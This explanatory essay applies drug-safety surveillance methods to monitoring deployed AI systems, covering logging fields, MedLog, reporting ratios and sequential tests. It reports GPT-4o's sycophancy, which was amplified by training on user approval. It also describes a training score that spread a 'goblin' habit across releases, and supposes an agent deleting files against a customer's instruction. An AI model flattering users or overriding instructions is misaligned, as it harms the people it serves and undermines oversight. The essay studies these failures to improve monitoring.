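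OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is broadly consistent with this. The company's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests. But none of the checks before release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused on what a malicious user might do. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of users who had tried it.

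The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Approval ratings also helped cause the problem. During training, a model learns to produce answers that score higher, and the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. Sharma and colleagues later found the same bias in users' ratings of Claude, where potentially harmful conversations received a thumbs up more often than average. A company that watches only its approval figures could therefore mistake this kind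 of harm for an improvement. Some users remained so attached to GPT-4o that they tried to build their own versions when they faced losing it in February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

The episode is mixed evidence for slow harm. The model changed abruptly and conspicuously, and OpenAI recognised the change within three days without needing old transcripts. But the puzzling emails had arrived a month before the update, so restoring the previous version may not have removed whatever prompted them. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the New York Times's conclusion that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much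 on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### A harmless habit that spread across releases

Behaviour can also drift from one model version to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

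OpenAI found the habit partly by luck. After users complained that the new model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found these increases especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures were far more noticeable, and analysts broke down live traffic by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. The analysts then examined answers that the models had written during training. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, a training score designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers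 that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same task that did not.

The habit had meanwhile spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, probably because OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026 and removed the faulty score, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than its predecessor. So OpenAI told Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (Willison, 2026, published the wording).

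To trace the cause, OpenAI needed live conversations labelled with the model version and personality setting, training answers with their scores, and the examples used for later training. To measure the original rise, it also needed text, or at least word counts, from before November, because a stored label such as "friendly tone" would not have helped.

The word "goblin" is also very easy to search for. Wrong advice about how long to wait between painkiller doses contains no such telltale word, so a drift towards it could easily go unexplained for longer than the five months or so it took to explain the goblins.

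### What happens after the conversation

Most of the harm, like the liver damage in the painkiller example, happens outside the conversation. If a user quits a job on a chatbot's advice, the provider learns about it only if the user comes back and mentions it. Sharma and colleagues searched for such mentions and found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and often acted on it, in about one conversation in 2,100. A user regretted something they had done under Claude's influence, such as sending a message it had drafted, in about one conversation in 5,600.

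The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will never return to the same conversation to complain. This is reasonable, but it assumes the classifier raised few false alarms, and they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check it against. The missing cases probably also differ from the ones they found. People who regretted an action tended to rate the conversation badly, while those who had adopted a false belief rated it better than average.

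An AI provider is like a pharmacy without access to hospital records. With only Kaiser's pharmacy records, Graham and colleagues would have missed the heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib, and would have assumed that those who kept collecting the drug were satisfied with it. The provider is a little better off because people often tell chatbots about their lives.

Doctors, by contrast, may know the clinical outcome but lack the transcripts. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot might have played a harmful part in their illness. Without transcripts, the review could not establish what the chatbots had written or whether the illness came first. Moore and colleagues' own study had some evidence of outcomes, because journalists had confirmed some of the events that participants described,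 but it had no official diagnoses.

Surveys can reach people who never complain, and they can include direct questions about work, health and relationships. They also help measure exposure. One national survey that Moore and colleagues cite found that 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health. But respondents can report only the harm they recognise. The mothers in the DES study had to remember taking a medicine, which is much easier than noticing that one's judgement has changed.

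Randomised trials avoid this difficulty by assigning some people to use a chatbot and others to use a different one or none, then measuring how everyone is doing. Sharma and colleagues mention two such trials of sustained use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being, which is not the same as finding harm. Moore and colleagues cite a trial of a therapy chatbot in which users' symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. Trials like these are good at measuring average effects but much less likely to detect a severe spiral that affects very few users, just as drug trials miss rare side effects.

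A panel of consenting users would come closest to letting researchers match conversations with later harm, as they can match pharmacy records with hospital records. Members would agree in advance to share their conversations over months or years, and either to answer regular questions about their lives or to let researchers see their medical records. Most members would come to no harm, so the panel would supply the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked. Researchers could also use it to track things that never appear in a log. Williams and Scurrell suggest measuring dependence partly by how long people's sessions last and how often they return, which providers can measure from their own logs. But they also want to know whether chatbots are displacing human contact and how well people perform tasks unaided, which requires asking or testing the users.

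People choose whether to join a panel, and those who do may withhold their most revealing conversations. Three of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study felt that someone was watching them, and they seem unlikely to have joined a panel at the time.

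## What each record has to contain

Even a panel of consenting users might show that people were coming to harm without showing why. An investigator needs particular facts to judge what caused a single bad outcome, and the people who assess reports of suspected drug side effects have had decades to work out which ones.

### The facts behind a judgement of cause

Suppose a doctor reports that a patient's liver has failed. The assessor will want to know which product the patient took, at what dose and for what illness, because the illness itself may damage the liver. The dates matter even more, since a drug can't have caused a reaction that began before the first dose. Other medicines the patient was taking could also be the cause. The assessor will also ask what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) and whether the reaction came back when they took it again (rechallenge).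 A reaction that fades and then returns is strong evidence that the drug caused it, although some reactions fade anyway and many are too dangerous to risk twice.

Assessors can combine these facts with a scored questionnaire such as the Naranjo scale. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* warns that such tools have significant limitations, and no tool can make up for facts missing from the record.

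To measure how often the facts are there, Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, introduced a completeness score for reports in the World Health Organization's global database. A report starts at 1, and each missing item lowers the score:

| Missing item | Score multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Time from start of treatment to reaction | 0.5 |
| Reason for treatment, outcome, patient's sex, patient's age | 0.7 for each |
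| Dose, country, reporter's profession, type of report, free-text comments | 0.9 for each |

A report that lacks both the timing and the patient's age therefore scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and one with none of the ten items scores 0.07. Bergvall and colleagues multiplied the penalties rather than subtracting them so that a single important gap could lower the score a lot. They call a report well documented if it scores more than 0.8, which requires all of the first five items and all but at most two of the others.

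A high score does not mean that the drug caused the reaction, because a precise onset time earns full credit even if it makes the drug an unlikely cause. Three medically trained experts chose the weights by consensus, so they are informed opinion rather than measurements. The score also leaves out dechallenge because it is not always possible, for example after a vaccination.

Only 13% of the 3.3 million reports that entered the database between January 2007 and January 2012 were well documented. The share was 24% for reports from doctors and 4% for those from members of the public. A lack of medical training cannot fully explain this gap, because more than half of the public's reports in Denmark and Norway were well documented, a higher share than for doctors there.

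More recent figures are no better. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* (Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn, 2023) found that 11.3% of the country's reports from 2017 were well documented. *Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026) adapted the score to the European database and found that 10.1% of German reports from the last quarter of 2021 were well documented. Even basic facts are often missing. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that only 60.4% of reports in the FDA's database, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines, gave the patient's age.

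Japan does much better on this measure. *High-quality reports and their characteristics in the Japanese Adverse Drug Event Report* (Tsuchiya, Obara and colleagues, 2021) applied a slightly modified score to 607,361 reports and classed 52.8% as well documented. But only 0.9% reached the top grade of an older WHO scheme, which also requires information on rechallenge (giving the patient the drug again). Eight of the ten most common drugs in these reports were cancer drugs, probably because doctors often restart those at a lower dose once a patient's blood counts recover. Anyone who studied only these reports would therefore learn mostly about cancer treatment.

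The Japanese data also show that reports of slow harm tend to lack the dates needed to judge timing, which carries the most weight in the score. Methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, can lead to an overgrowth of white blood cells, typically after about five years. More than 90% of the reports of this disorder lacked either the date when treatment began or the date when the disorder began, although 60 to 80% gave the patient's sex, age and outcome. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that the dates were hard to establish because the delay was long and there was no clear starting point.

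### Why the product name is not enough

Biological medicines, such as insulin, come from living cells or other biological sources, and a small change in manufacturing can affect how patients' immune systems respond to them. Between 1998 and 2004, a growing number of European patients who took drugs to stimulate red blood cell production developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making those cells. *Biosimilars 101* links the increase to a manufacturing change in one product, Eprex. Only three drugs of this type were on the market, yet identifying the one responsible took a lot of time and effort.

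A batch number can link a drug reaction to a particular production run. In *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*, Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues (2019) looked for batch numbers in European reports from January 2011 to June 2016. Reporters had named biological medicines as suspected causes 52,591 times. The researchers could identify the product in 96.7% of these cases but the batch in only 20.5%. The share with a batch number ranged from 1.8% for a fertility hormone to 69.3% for immunoglobulins, which are antibodies from donated blood. The share showed no clear trend over the period, although EU legislation from 2012 specifically addresses the traceability of these medicines.

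Often the person who files a report can no longer find the batch number. *Initial Results of a Prospective Study and Identification of New Strategies* describes a hospital where the patient files that researchers checked gave neither the brand nor the batch of medicines made from blood plasma. Staff generally threw the packaging away straight after giving the medicine, and for only a few hours afterwards could they work out the batch from the remaining stock. Nobody could identify the batch in three of the four adverse event reports made during the study.

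### The equivalent facts for an AI system

In AI, the closest thing to a batch number is the code that identifies the model snapshot. A provider is in a better position than the hospital staff were, because its servers can attach this code to every answer automatically and at almost no cost. They have to do so when the answer is generated, because companies often release an update to some users before others, so the date of a conversation may not be enough to identify the snapshot later.

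Several other things can change an answer. The system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator, such as a pharmacy or a bank, gives the model before any user writes to it. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. Some products search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's input, and some keep notes, usually called memory, about a user from one session to the next. A pseudonymous identifier is a code that links the sessions of one person or one agent without giving a name.

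| Field | Nearest equivalent in a drug report | A question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Product and batch number | Did the fault begin with a new version of the model? |
| System prompt | Doctor's instructions to the patient | Did the operator's instructions encourage the bad answer? |
| Sampling settings | None | Did a setting make unusual answers more likely? |
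| Tools offered | None | Could the agent have checked the fact, or did it have no means to? |
| Tool calls and results | Tests and procedures | Did the agent really send the payment, or only write that it had? |
| Retrieved documents | Other medicines taken | Did the error come from a document? |
| Memory carried over | Medical history | Did something from last month's session affect today's answer? |
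| Reasoning trace | Free-text comments | Did the agent mention the warning before it went ahead? |
| Safety scores | Laboratory results | Did the filter miss the case, or did staff ignore an alert? |
| User feedback | Patient's own account | Did the user object at the time? |
| Time | Dates of treatment and reaction | Did the fault start before or after a given change? |
| Pseudonymous identifier | Patient code | Did forty similar requests come from one person or from forty? |

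Each record has to contain the model version, the system prompt and the exact time. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt shortly before it began restoring the previous version, so an investigator would need all three to work out which change had reduced the model's flattery.

The record must include a copy of any memory and retrieved documents as they were at the time of the interaction, or a reference to a saved version, because both change. If a product keeps only the latest version of its notes about a user, nobody can later see what the notes contained on the day of a bad answer.

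The list has no exact counterpart to dechallenge or rechallenge, though an investigator may be able to do the missing test later with the kind of rerun that Balendran and colleagues propose. The list also omits the outcome because few AI providers could fill in that field, although a drug report without it loses 30% of its score.

### One fault at four levels of detail

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers customers a chat assistant built on another company's model. In late March, five customers complain that it told them to take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (also called acetaminophen) every three hours. Someone who did this around the clock would take sixteen tablets a day, but the usual advice is to take no more than eight and to wait at least four hours between doses.

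The chain could have stored daily counts of conversations, a topic label and safety score for each conversation, the text of the conversations, or the full transcript with its technical context. Its choice determines how many of the possible explanations its staff can rule out.

| Possible explanation | Least detail that rules it out | What the staff find |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant had more users, and so more errors at the usual rate | Daily counts | The number of conversations was steady |
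| More customers were asking about doses | Labels | Dosage questions kept the same share of the total |
| The customers misremembered the advice | Text only | The three-hour interval is in the assistant's answers |
| The customers had claimed that a doctor approved it | Text only | All five asked a plain question |
| The assistant had always made this mistake now and then | Text only | There are 40 such answers since 3 March and none in February |
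| The provider had changed the model | Full transcript with context | The snapshot was the same in February and March |
| The chain had changed the system prompt | Full transcript with context | The prompt was the same |
| Someone had changed the sampling settings | Full transcript with context | The settings were the same |
| Notes from earlier sessions had misled the assistant | Full transcript with context | The memory was empty in all 40 cases |

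With only labels, the staff might well have concluded that nothing was wrong. The safety filter had scored all the faulty conversations as harmless, because each was a polite answer to an ordinary question. With the text, the staff could confirm the complaints, find another 35 cases and, if the chain still had the conversations from February, date the start of the problem to 3 March. But they couldn't tell from the text what changed that day, so the chain and the provider could each go on blaming the other.

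The full transcripts show that in all 40 cases, the assistant had searched the chain's product leaflets and retrieved one that staff had scanned again on 3 March. A scanning error had changed "4 hours" to "3 hours". When other customers asked similar questions, the assistant did not retrieve that leaflet and gave the correct advice. These unaffected conversations serve the same purpose as the control mothers in the DES study, because they show that the assistant did not retrieve the leaflet in every conversation.

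Even then, the leaflet may not be the whole cause. A different model might have warned the customer that three hours conflicts with the usual advice. The chain would be right to correct the leaflet, but the provider should probably also ask why its model copied such a dangerous mistake.

### MedLog, a proposed record for medical AI

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, have designed a standard record called MedLog for AI systems in healthcare. The software creates one record each time a model runs, and each record has nine fields:

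1. The header holds the time and the codes that link the steps of a longer task.
2. The model field identifies the exact version.
3. The user field identifies whoever or whatever called the model, which may be another program.
4. The target field identifies the patient or insurance claim that the answer concerns.
5. Inputs include the prompt and instructions.
6. Internal artifacts can include reasoning traces, retrieved documents, exchanges between agents and copies of a model's memory.
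7. Outputs are what the patient or clinician saw, plus any score that decides whether a person reviews the case.
8. Outcomes are what clinicians then did and what happened to the patient.
9. Feedback holds users' ratings and comments.

The sixth field is optional, although it holds much of what the pharmacy chain's staff needed.

A MedLog record grows over time. The first message goes to the log when the model starts work, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. Later messages add the answer and, perhaps months afterwards, the outcome. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome recorded after an answer did not necessarily result from it. They recommend recording how strong the link is between each answer and outcome, as a drug assessor might call a drug a possible or probable cause.

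The researchers tried MedLog in four places, and a pilot in Bern, Switzerland, showed most clearly why the fields need to be kept together. An AI system in an intensive care unit predicted circulatory failure, partly from laboratory tests. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, its average risk score fell from 0.18 when the latest test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The system was partly treating a lack of recent tests as a sign that staff weren't worried about the patient. To find this, the researchers needed the age of each test, the score and the outcome for the same patient at the same moment. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded the moments when important measurements were missing.

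In San Diego, a language model answered each question about patients' notes several times for a report on the quality of sepsis care. Its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but when the question was whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, it gave conflicting answers for 36.6% of patients. An investigator with only one of those answers on file could not have known whether it was typical.

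The paper's best example of gradual change comes from an existing monitoring system at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which used AI to predict who would need hospital care. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for a common blood test, and over the next 18 months the results drifted away from those in the model's training data. The monitoring system detected the drift in mid-2023 because it tracked the model's inputs. A simulation suggested that the drift would eventually have moved nearly 10% of patients' risk scores by more than 0.1% in absolute terms, and about 1% of them by more than 1%. Staff who watched only the predictions could easily have missed such a small effect.

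Noori and colleagues expect a hospital to produce gigabytes to terabytes of these records a day. A hospital may keep everything, but they also describe ways to keep less. It could record full detail during a trial period and after each major update, then switch to a random sample or to cases flagged by a risk score. It could also keep summaries for a long time and delete the detailed records sooner. They leave the exact periods to each institution.

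These savings make slow harm harder to detect. According to the paper, a log that records only risky-looking cases will be biased towards problems that people already recognise, and may miss failures that develop slowly in ordinary use. The pharmacy's safety filter would not have flagged any of its 40 cases. A random sample avoids that bias. Deleting the detail early is also a problem, because full records from the weeks after an update would be a very useful baseline if someone became suspicious a year later.

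MedLog can also store a reference to a document or test result instead of a copy, as the Bern pilot did. This saves space and limits copies of private data. But a reference is useful only while the original still exists unchanged. If the pharmacy chain had recorded just the leaflet's file name and then overwritten the file with a corrected version, staff who later opened the file would have found nothing wrong.

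Noori and colleagues leave demonstrating MedLog on agents to future work, so it is less certain how well the design would suit an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. A hospital's log would also miss conversations patients and doctors have with ordinary chatbots on their own phones. If managers judge a hospital by its log, staff could improve the figures by recording less, so Noori and colleagues recommend fixing the method of analysis in advance.

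### Logging standards

Two standards projects deal with AI logging beyond medicine. ISO/IEC 24970 covers event logging in AI systems. The European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It is one of the standards intended to support the EU AI Act, whose Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Both were still drafts in 2025.

Experience with drug reports suggests that an agreed format would not be enough, because somebody still has to fill it in. In Bergvall and colleagues' data, only 11% of reports in the current international format were well documented, compared with 22% in the format it was replacing. Different countries used the two formats, so the new one did not necessarily make reports worse. Among reports in the new format that came through the WHO programme's own online system, 29% were well documented, so the software people use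 to enter the facts may matter more than the format.

An AI system can fill in most fields automatically, which removes much of this problem, but a company cannot log what its supplier doesn't tell it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) considers recruitment software that relies on another company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. The AI Act makes the software's maker responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, but the maker depends on the model's provider for the technical information it needs. If the provider replaced the model without changing its name, the recruitment company could fill in every field and still have no record of the change.

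### Objections to recording this much

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing reasoning traces, but they concede that the traces may not reflect what drives the model, which is why some people doubt they are worth keeping. In the pharmacy example, a trace might mention the leaflet even though the model would have given the same answer without it, or omit the leaflet even though it caused the mistake.

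This is a good reason not to treat a trace as a reliable account of why the assistant acted, but a trace can still suggest what to check. If several traces mention a leaflet, staff can compare conversations in which the assistant retrieved it with conversations in which it didn't, which works even if the traces are inaccurate. Bergvall and colleagues gave free-text comments one of the lowest weights in their score, and a similar weight seems about right for traces. What a trace includes is also more informative than what it omits. If an agent deleted a customer's files after writing that the customer had asked it not to, it had clearly received the instruction. If the trace doesn't mention the instruction, the agent may have overlooked it or may just not have written about it.

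Investigators may not get the traces anyway. Noori and colleagues warn that large collections of traces could help a competitor imitate a model, which gives providers a reason to withhold them.

Recording more fields does mean storing more personal data overall, which is the other objection, but some fields add very little. The codes for the model snapshot, system prompt, sampling settings and leaflet version reveal almost nothing about a customer, because thousands of customers share them. If the pharmacy chain had stored those four codes with its labels, its staff could have looked up the five complaints and seen that all of them involved the new leaflet, while the model, prompt and settings had stayed the same. They could then have found the mistake by reading just one answer and one leaflet, although they could not have found the other 35 cases that way.

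Memory and tool results are much more sensitive. An agent that looks up a delivery date may copy a whole inbox into the record. Noori and colleagues recommend pseudonymous codes, strict limits on who can open a record, and a log of everyone who does. These measures reduce the chance of misuse, but the hospital still holds the data, so someone could steal it or obtain it by court order.

The pseudonymous identifier is the hardest field to decide on. It links a person's conversations, and without it nobody can trace harm that builds up in one person over many sessions. The identifier itself contains no personal information, but a year of linked conversations could easily reveal who the person is, even without a name.

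## How many records it takes to see a rare or gradual change

A complete record helps explain a bad answer once someone has found it. Whether anyone notices that bad answers are becoming more common depends on how many records a company has, how it chose them, and how accurately it can label them.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a company tests a new model on 10,000 conversations before release and finds no dangerous advice about painkillers. If the model gives such advice in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three: when an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Here the limit is about 3 in 10,000, so a model that passed the test could still give the advice about 3,000 times a day in a product with ten million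 daily conversations.

A test of this size has about a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. To rule out a fault that frequent, the company would need roughly 30,000 conversations without the fault, and they would have to resemble real use. A test of any size would miss the fault if it included no questions about painkillers.

### Signals from complaints alone

Complaints come without any count of the conversations that went well. Voluntary drug reports have the same gap, and analysts work around it with disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix for all the others. Suppose a consumer agency has 10,000 complaints about AI assistants:

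| | Wrong dose advice | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other assistants | 96 | 9,504 | 9,600 |

Wrong doses make up 3% of the complaints about Assistant X (12 of 400) and 1% of all other complaints (96 of 9,600). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set the thresholds that many analysts still use: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and is 12.6 in this example. These criteria produced 481 signals from three years of reports on 15 drugs newly marketed in the UK. Of these signals, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, which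 left about 80 to investigate.

The method needs no exposure data because it uses only shares of complaints. If Assistant X doubled its users and every kind of complaint doubled with them, the ratio would still be 3. But the ratio changes when people's reasons for complaining change. If a news story prompted 12 more users to report old mistakes about doses, the ratio would rise to 5.8. If the company instead fixed a bug that had caused 200 of the other complaints, it would rise to 6, although the assistant's medical advice was no worse than before. If every assistant had the same fault, the ratio would be about 1 no matter how many people were harmed.

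Drug regulators have investigated false signals of this kind. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how an unusually large share of reports linked statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. An FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increased risk. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) notes that recent studies have found publicity to be less of a problem than once feared, and suggests tracking the ratio over time to see whether a jump follows a news story. It also advises against using these ratios to rank products by safety, and recommends healthcare databases for harms that are common even without the drug. For AI, the equivalent of those databases would be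 a provider's own logs.

Very small counts can produce alarming ratios of observed to expected reports, so analysts often apply Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when there is little data. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* uses a simple version that adds 0.5 to both numbers. One report where analysts expected 0.1 is a tenfold excess, but shrinkage reduces the ratio to 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5. A hundred reports where they expected ten is also a tenfold excess, but shrinkage reduces it only to 9.6. The paper's criteria for a signal also require at least three reports and a lower confidence limit above the no-excess value, so only the larger count would qualify.

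### Watching a count month by month

A company with its own logs can count faulty conversations and test every month whether the count is too high. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Twelve tests on separate months of data, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. If each test instead uses all the data so far, the tests share data, so the overall rate is lower but still well above 5%.

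Vaccine researchers correct for this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which gets weekly data from electronic health records, uses it to monitor all new childhood vaccines, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied it monthly. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the form for counts of rare events, which assumes that they follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate. If c is the number of cases so far and µ is the number expected at the normal rate, the test score is

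LLR = (µ − c) + c × ln(c/µ)

whenever c is larger than µ, and zero otherwise. LLR stands for log likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the data fit a raised rate than the normal one. An older test by Wald required analysts to choose the size of the increase in advance, whereas the maximised version uses whichever increase fits the data best. Analysts raise the alarm when the score reaches a critical value, which they calculate beforehand so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole surveillance period is 5%. For a period long enough to expect 60 cases, the critical value is 3.86.

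Suppose a company checks 50,000 random conversations a month and normally finds five faulty ones. These figures are invented, and the last column of the table is for another method, the cumulative sum chart.

| Month | Cases | Cases so far | Expected so far | LLR | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 22 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 |
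| 5 | 8 | 30 | 25 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 39 | 30 | 1.23 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 49 | 35 | 2.49 | 10 |
| 8 | 11 | 60 | 40 | 4.33 | 15 |

The sequential test raises the alarm in month 8. An uncorrected 5% test would have raised it in month 7, so in this case protecting against false alarms delays the alarm by a month.

The cumulative sum chart starts at zero. Each month, staff add the number of new cases to the running total and subtract an allowance, here six, which lies between the normal monthly count and the higher count they want to detect. If the result is negative, they reset it to zero. They choose the alarm level, often by simulation, to keep false alarms acceptably rare. With an alarm level of 12, this chart would also have raised an alarm in month 8.

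The two methods differ more when a product has a long quiet history. If a year of exactly five cases a month had come before these eight months, the sequential test would compare 120 cases with an expected 100, and its score would be only 1.88 because the quiet year would dilute the rise. The chart would still be at 15, because the earlier quiet months would not lower its score. The chart is therefore better suited to detecting slow drift in an established product, provided the allowance is right. With an allowance of six, a lasting rise from five cases a month to six would increase the chart's score only by chance. To catch that rise, staff would need an allowance of about 5.5 and a higher alarm level, and they would have to wait longer.

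Sequential testing needs a longer maximum period than a single test, but it often finishes sooner. For an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase, a single test needs enough data to expect about 29 cases at the normal rate. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, the sequential test needs a limit of 50 expected cases for the same chance, but when it signals, it does so after about 20 expected cases on average. They also found that waiting for at least three or four cases before allowing an alarm often helps, because the critical value can then be lower.

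All of this assumes the company knows its normal rate. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, checked that assumption using records of H1N1 flu vaccinations. They chose 93 outcomes the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, and compared their rates after vaccination with rates from the previous year. Many seemed to have changed anyway. Correcting for this error made a bigger difference than correcting for repeated testing. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar problem in the early days of the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Recorded seizure rates changed over time, most likely because data collection had improved, and this change made an older vaccine look safer than its replacement.

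An AI company could copy Schuemie and colleagues by applying its monthly test to behaviours that an update should not affect, such as how often the model names the wrong capital city. If that rate also seemed to rise, staff should suspect a measurement error before concluding that the model has changed.

Old data can also change after a test has used them. A company may relabel its old transcripts with a better classifier, and users may delete conversations. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume the data stay fixed. The company should therefore keep a record of the counts used in each earlier test.

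### A rise from 1.0 to 1.2 in 10,000

A 20% increase is much harder to detect than the one in the table. Suppose a behaviour's normal rate is exactly 1.0 per 10,000 conversations and an update raises it to 1.2. The company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and it will test only once.

Let m be the number of cases expected at the normal rate. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √m. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above m. After the update, the company should expect 1.2m cases, with a standard deviation of √(1.2m). For an 80% chance of detection, this new average has to be 0.842 of its own standard deviations above the alarm level. The increase of 0.2m has to cover both distances:

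0.2m = 1.645√m + 0.842√(1.2m)

Dividing by √m gives 0.2√m = 2.567, so √m is 12.8 and m is about 165. At one case per 10,000 conversations, the company would need about 1.65 million conversations to expect 165 cases without the change. It would expect 198 with the change, and it would raise the alarm at about 186.

This assumes perfect labels. In practice an AI classifier would have to do most of the labelling, since nobody can read 1.65 million conversations. Suppose it catches every real case but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 10,000 conversations it flags about ten harmless ones and the one real case, or 11 in total. After the update it flags 11.2. The increase is still 0.2 per 10,000, but it is now only 1.8% of the flags instead of 20% of the cases. The same calculation, with m now standing for flags, is

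0.0182m = 1.645√m + 0.842√(1.018m)

which gives about 18,800 flags. At 11 flags per 10,000 conversations, the company needs about 17 million conversations, ten times as many as before, because of a classifier that is right about 99.9% of harmless conversations.

| Conditions | Conversations needed | Provider checking 100,000 a day | Customer with 50,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known normal rate, perfect labels | 1.65 million | 17 days | 33 months |
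| Normal rate estimated from an equally large older sample, perfect labels | 3.4 million from each period | 34 days, plus the old sample | Nearly 6 years, plus the old sample |
| Known normal rate, 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations flagged | 17 million | Nearly 6 months | 28 years |
| As above, and the classifier catches only one real case in five | 400 million | 11 years | Over 600 years |

The second row matters for retention because a company that did not measure the old rate at the time needs millions of old conversations to measure it afterwards. The last row is plausible, since *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge monitoring transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns.

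If people check every flagged conversation and discard the false alarms, the number of conversations needed falls back to 1.65 million, of which they would have to read about 1,800. This is one reason to scan transcripts in two stages. Human review of flagged conversations does not recover the cases that the classifier misses.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

There is also a formula for removing classifier errors from a rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out using two measures of accuracy: sensitivity, the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

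true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting a flagged rate of 11.2 per 10,000 for a specificity of 0.999 and perfect sensitivity gives the true rate of 1.2 per 10,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does the reverse, converting an acceptable true rate into the flagged rate at which a company should act.

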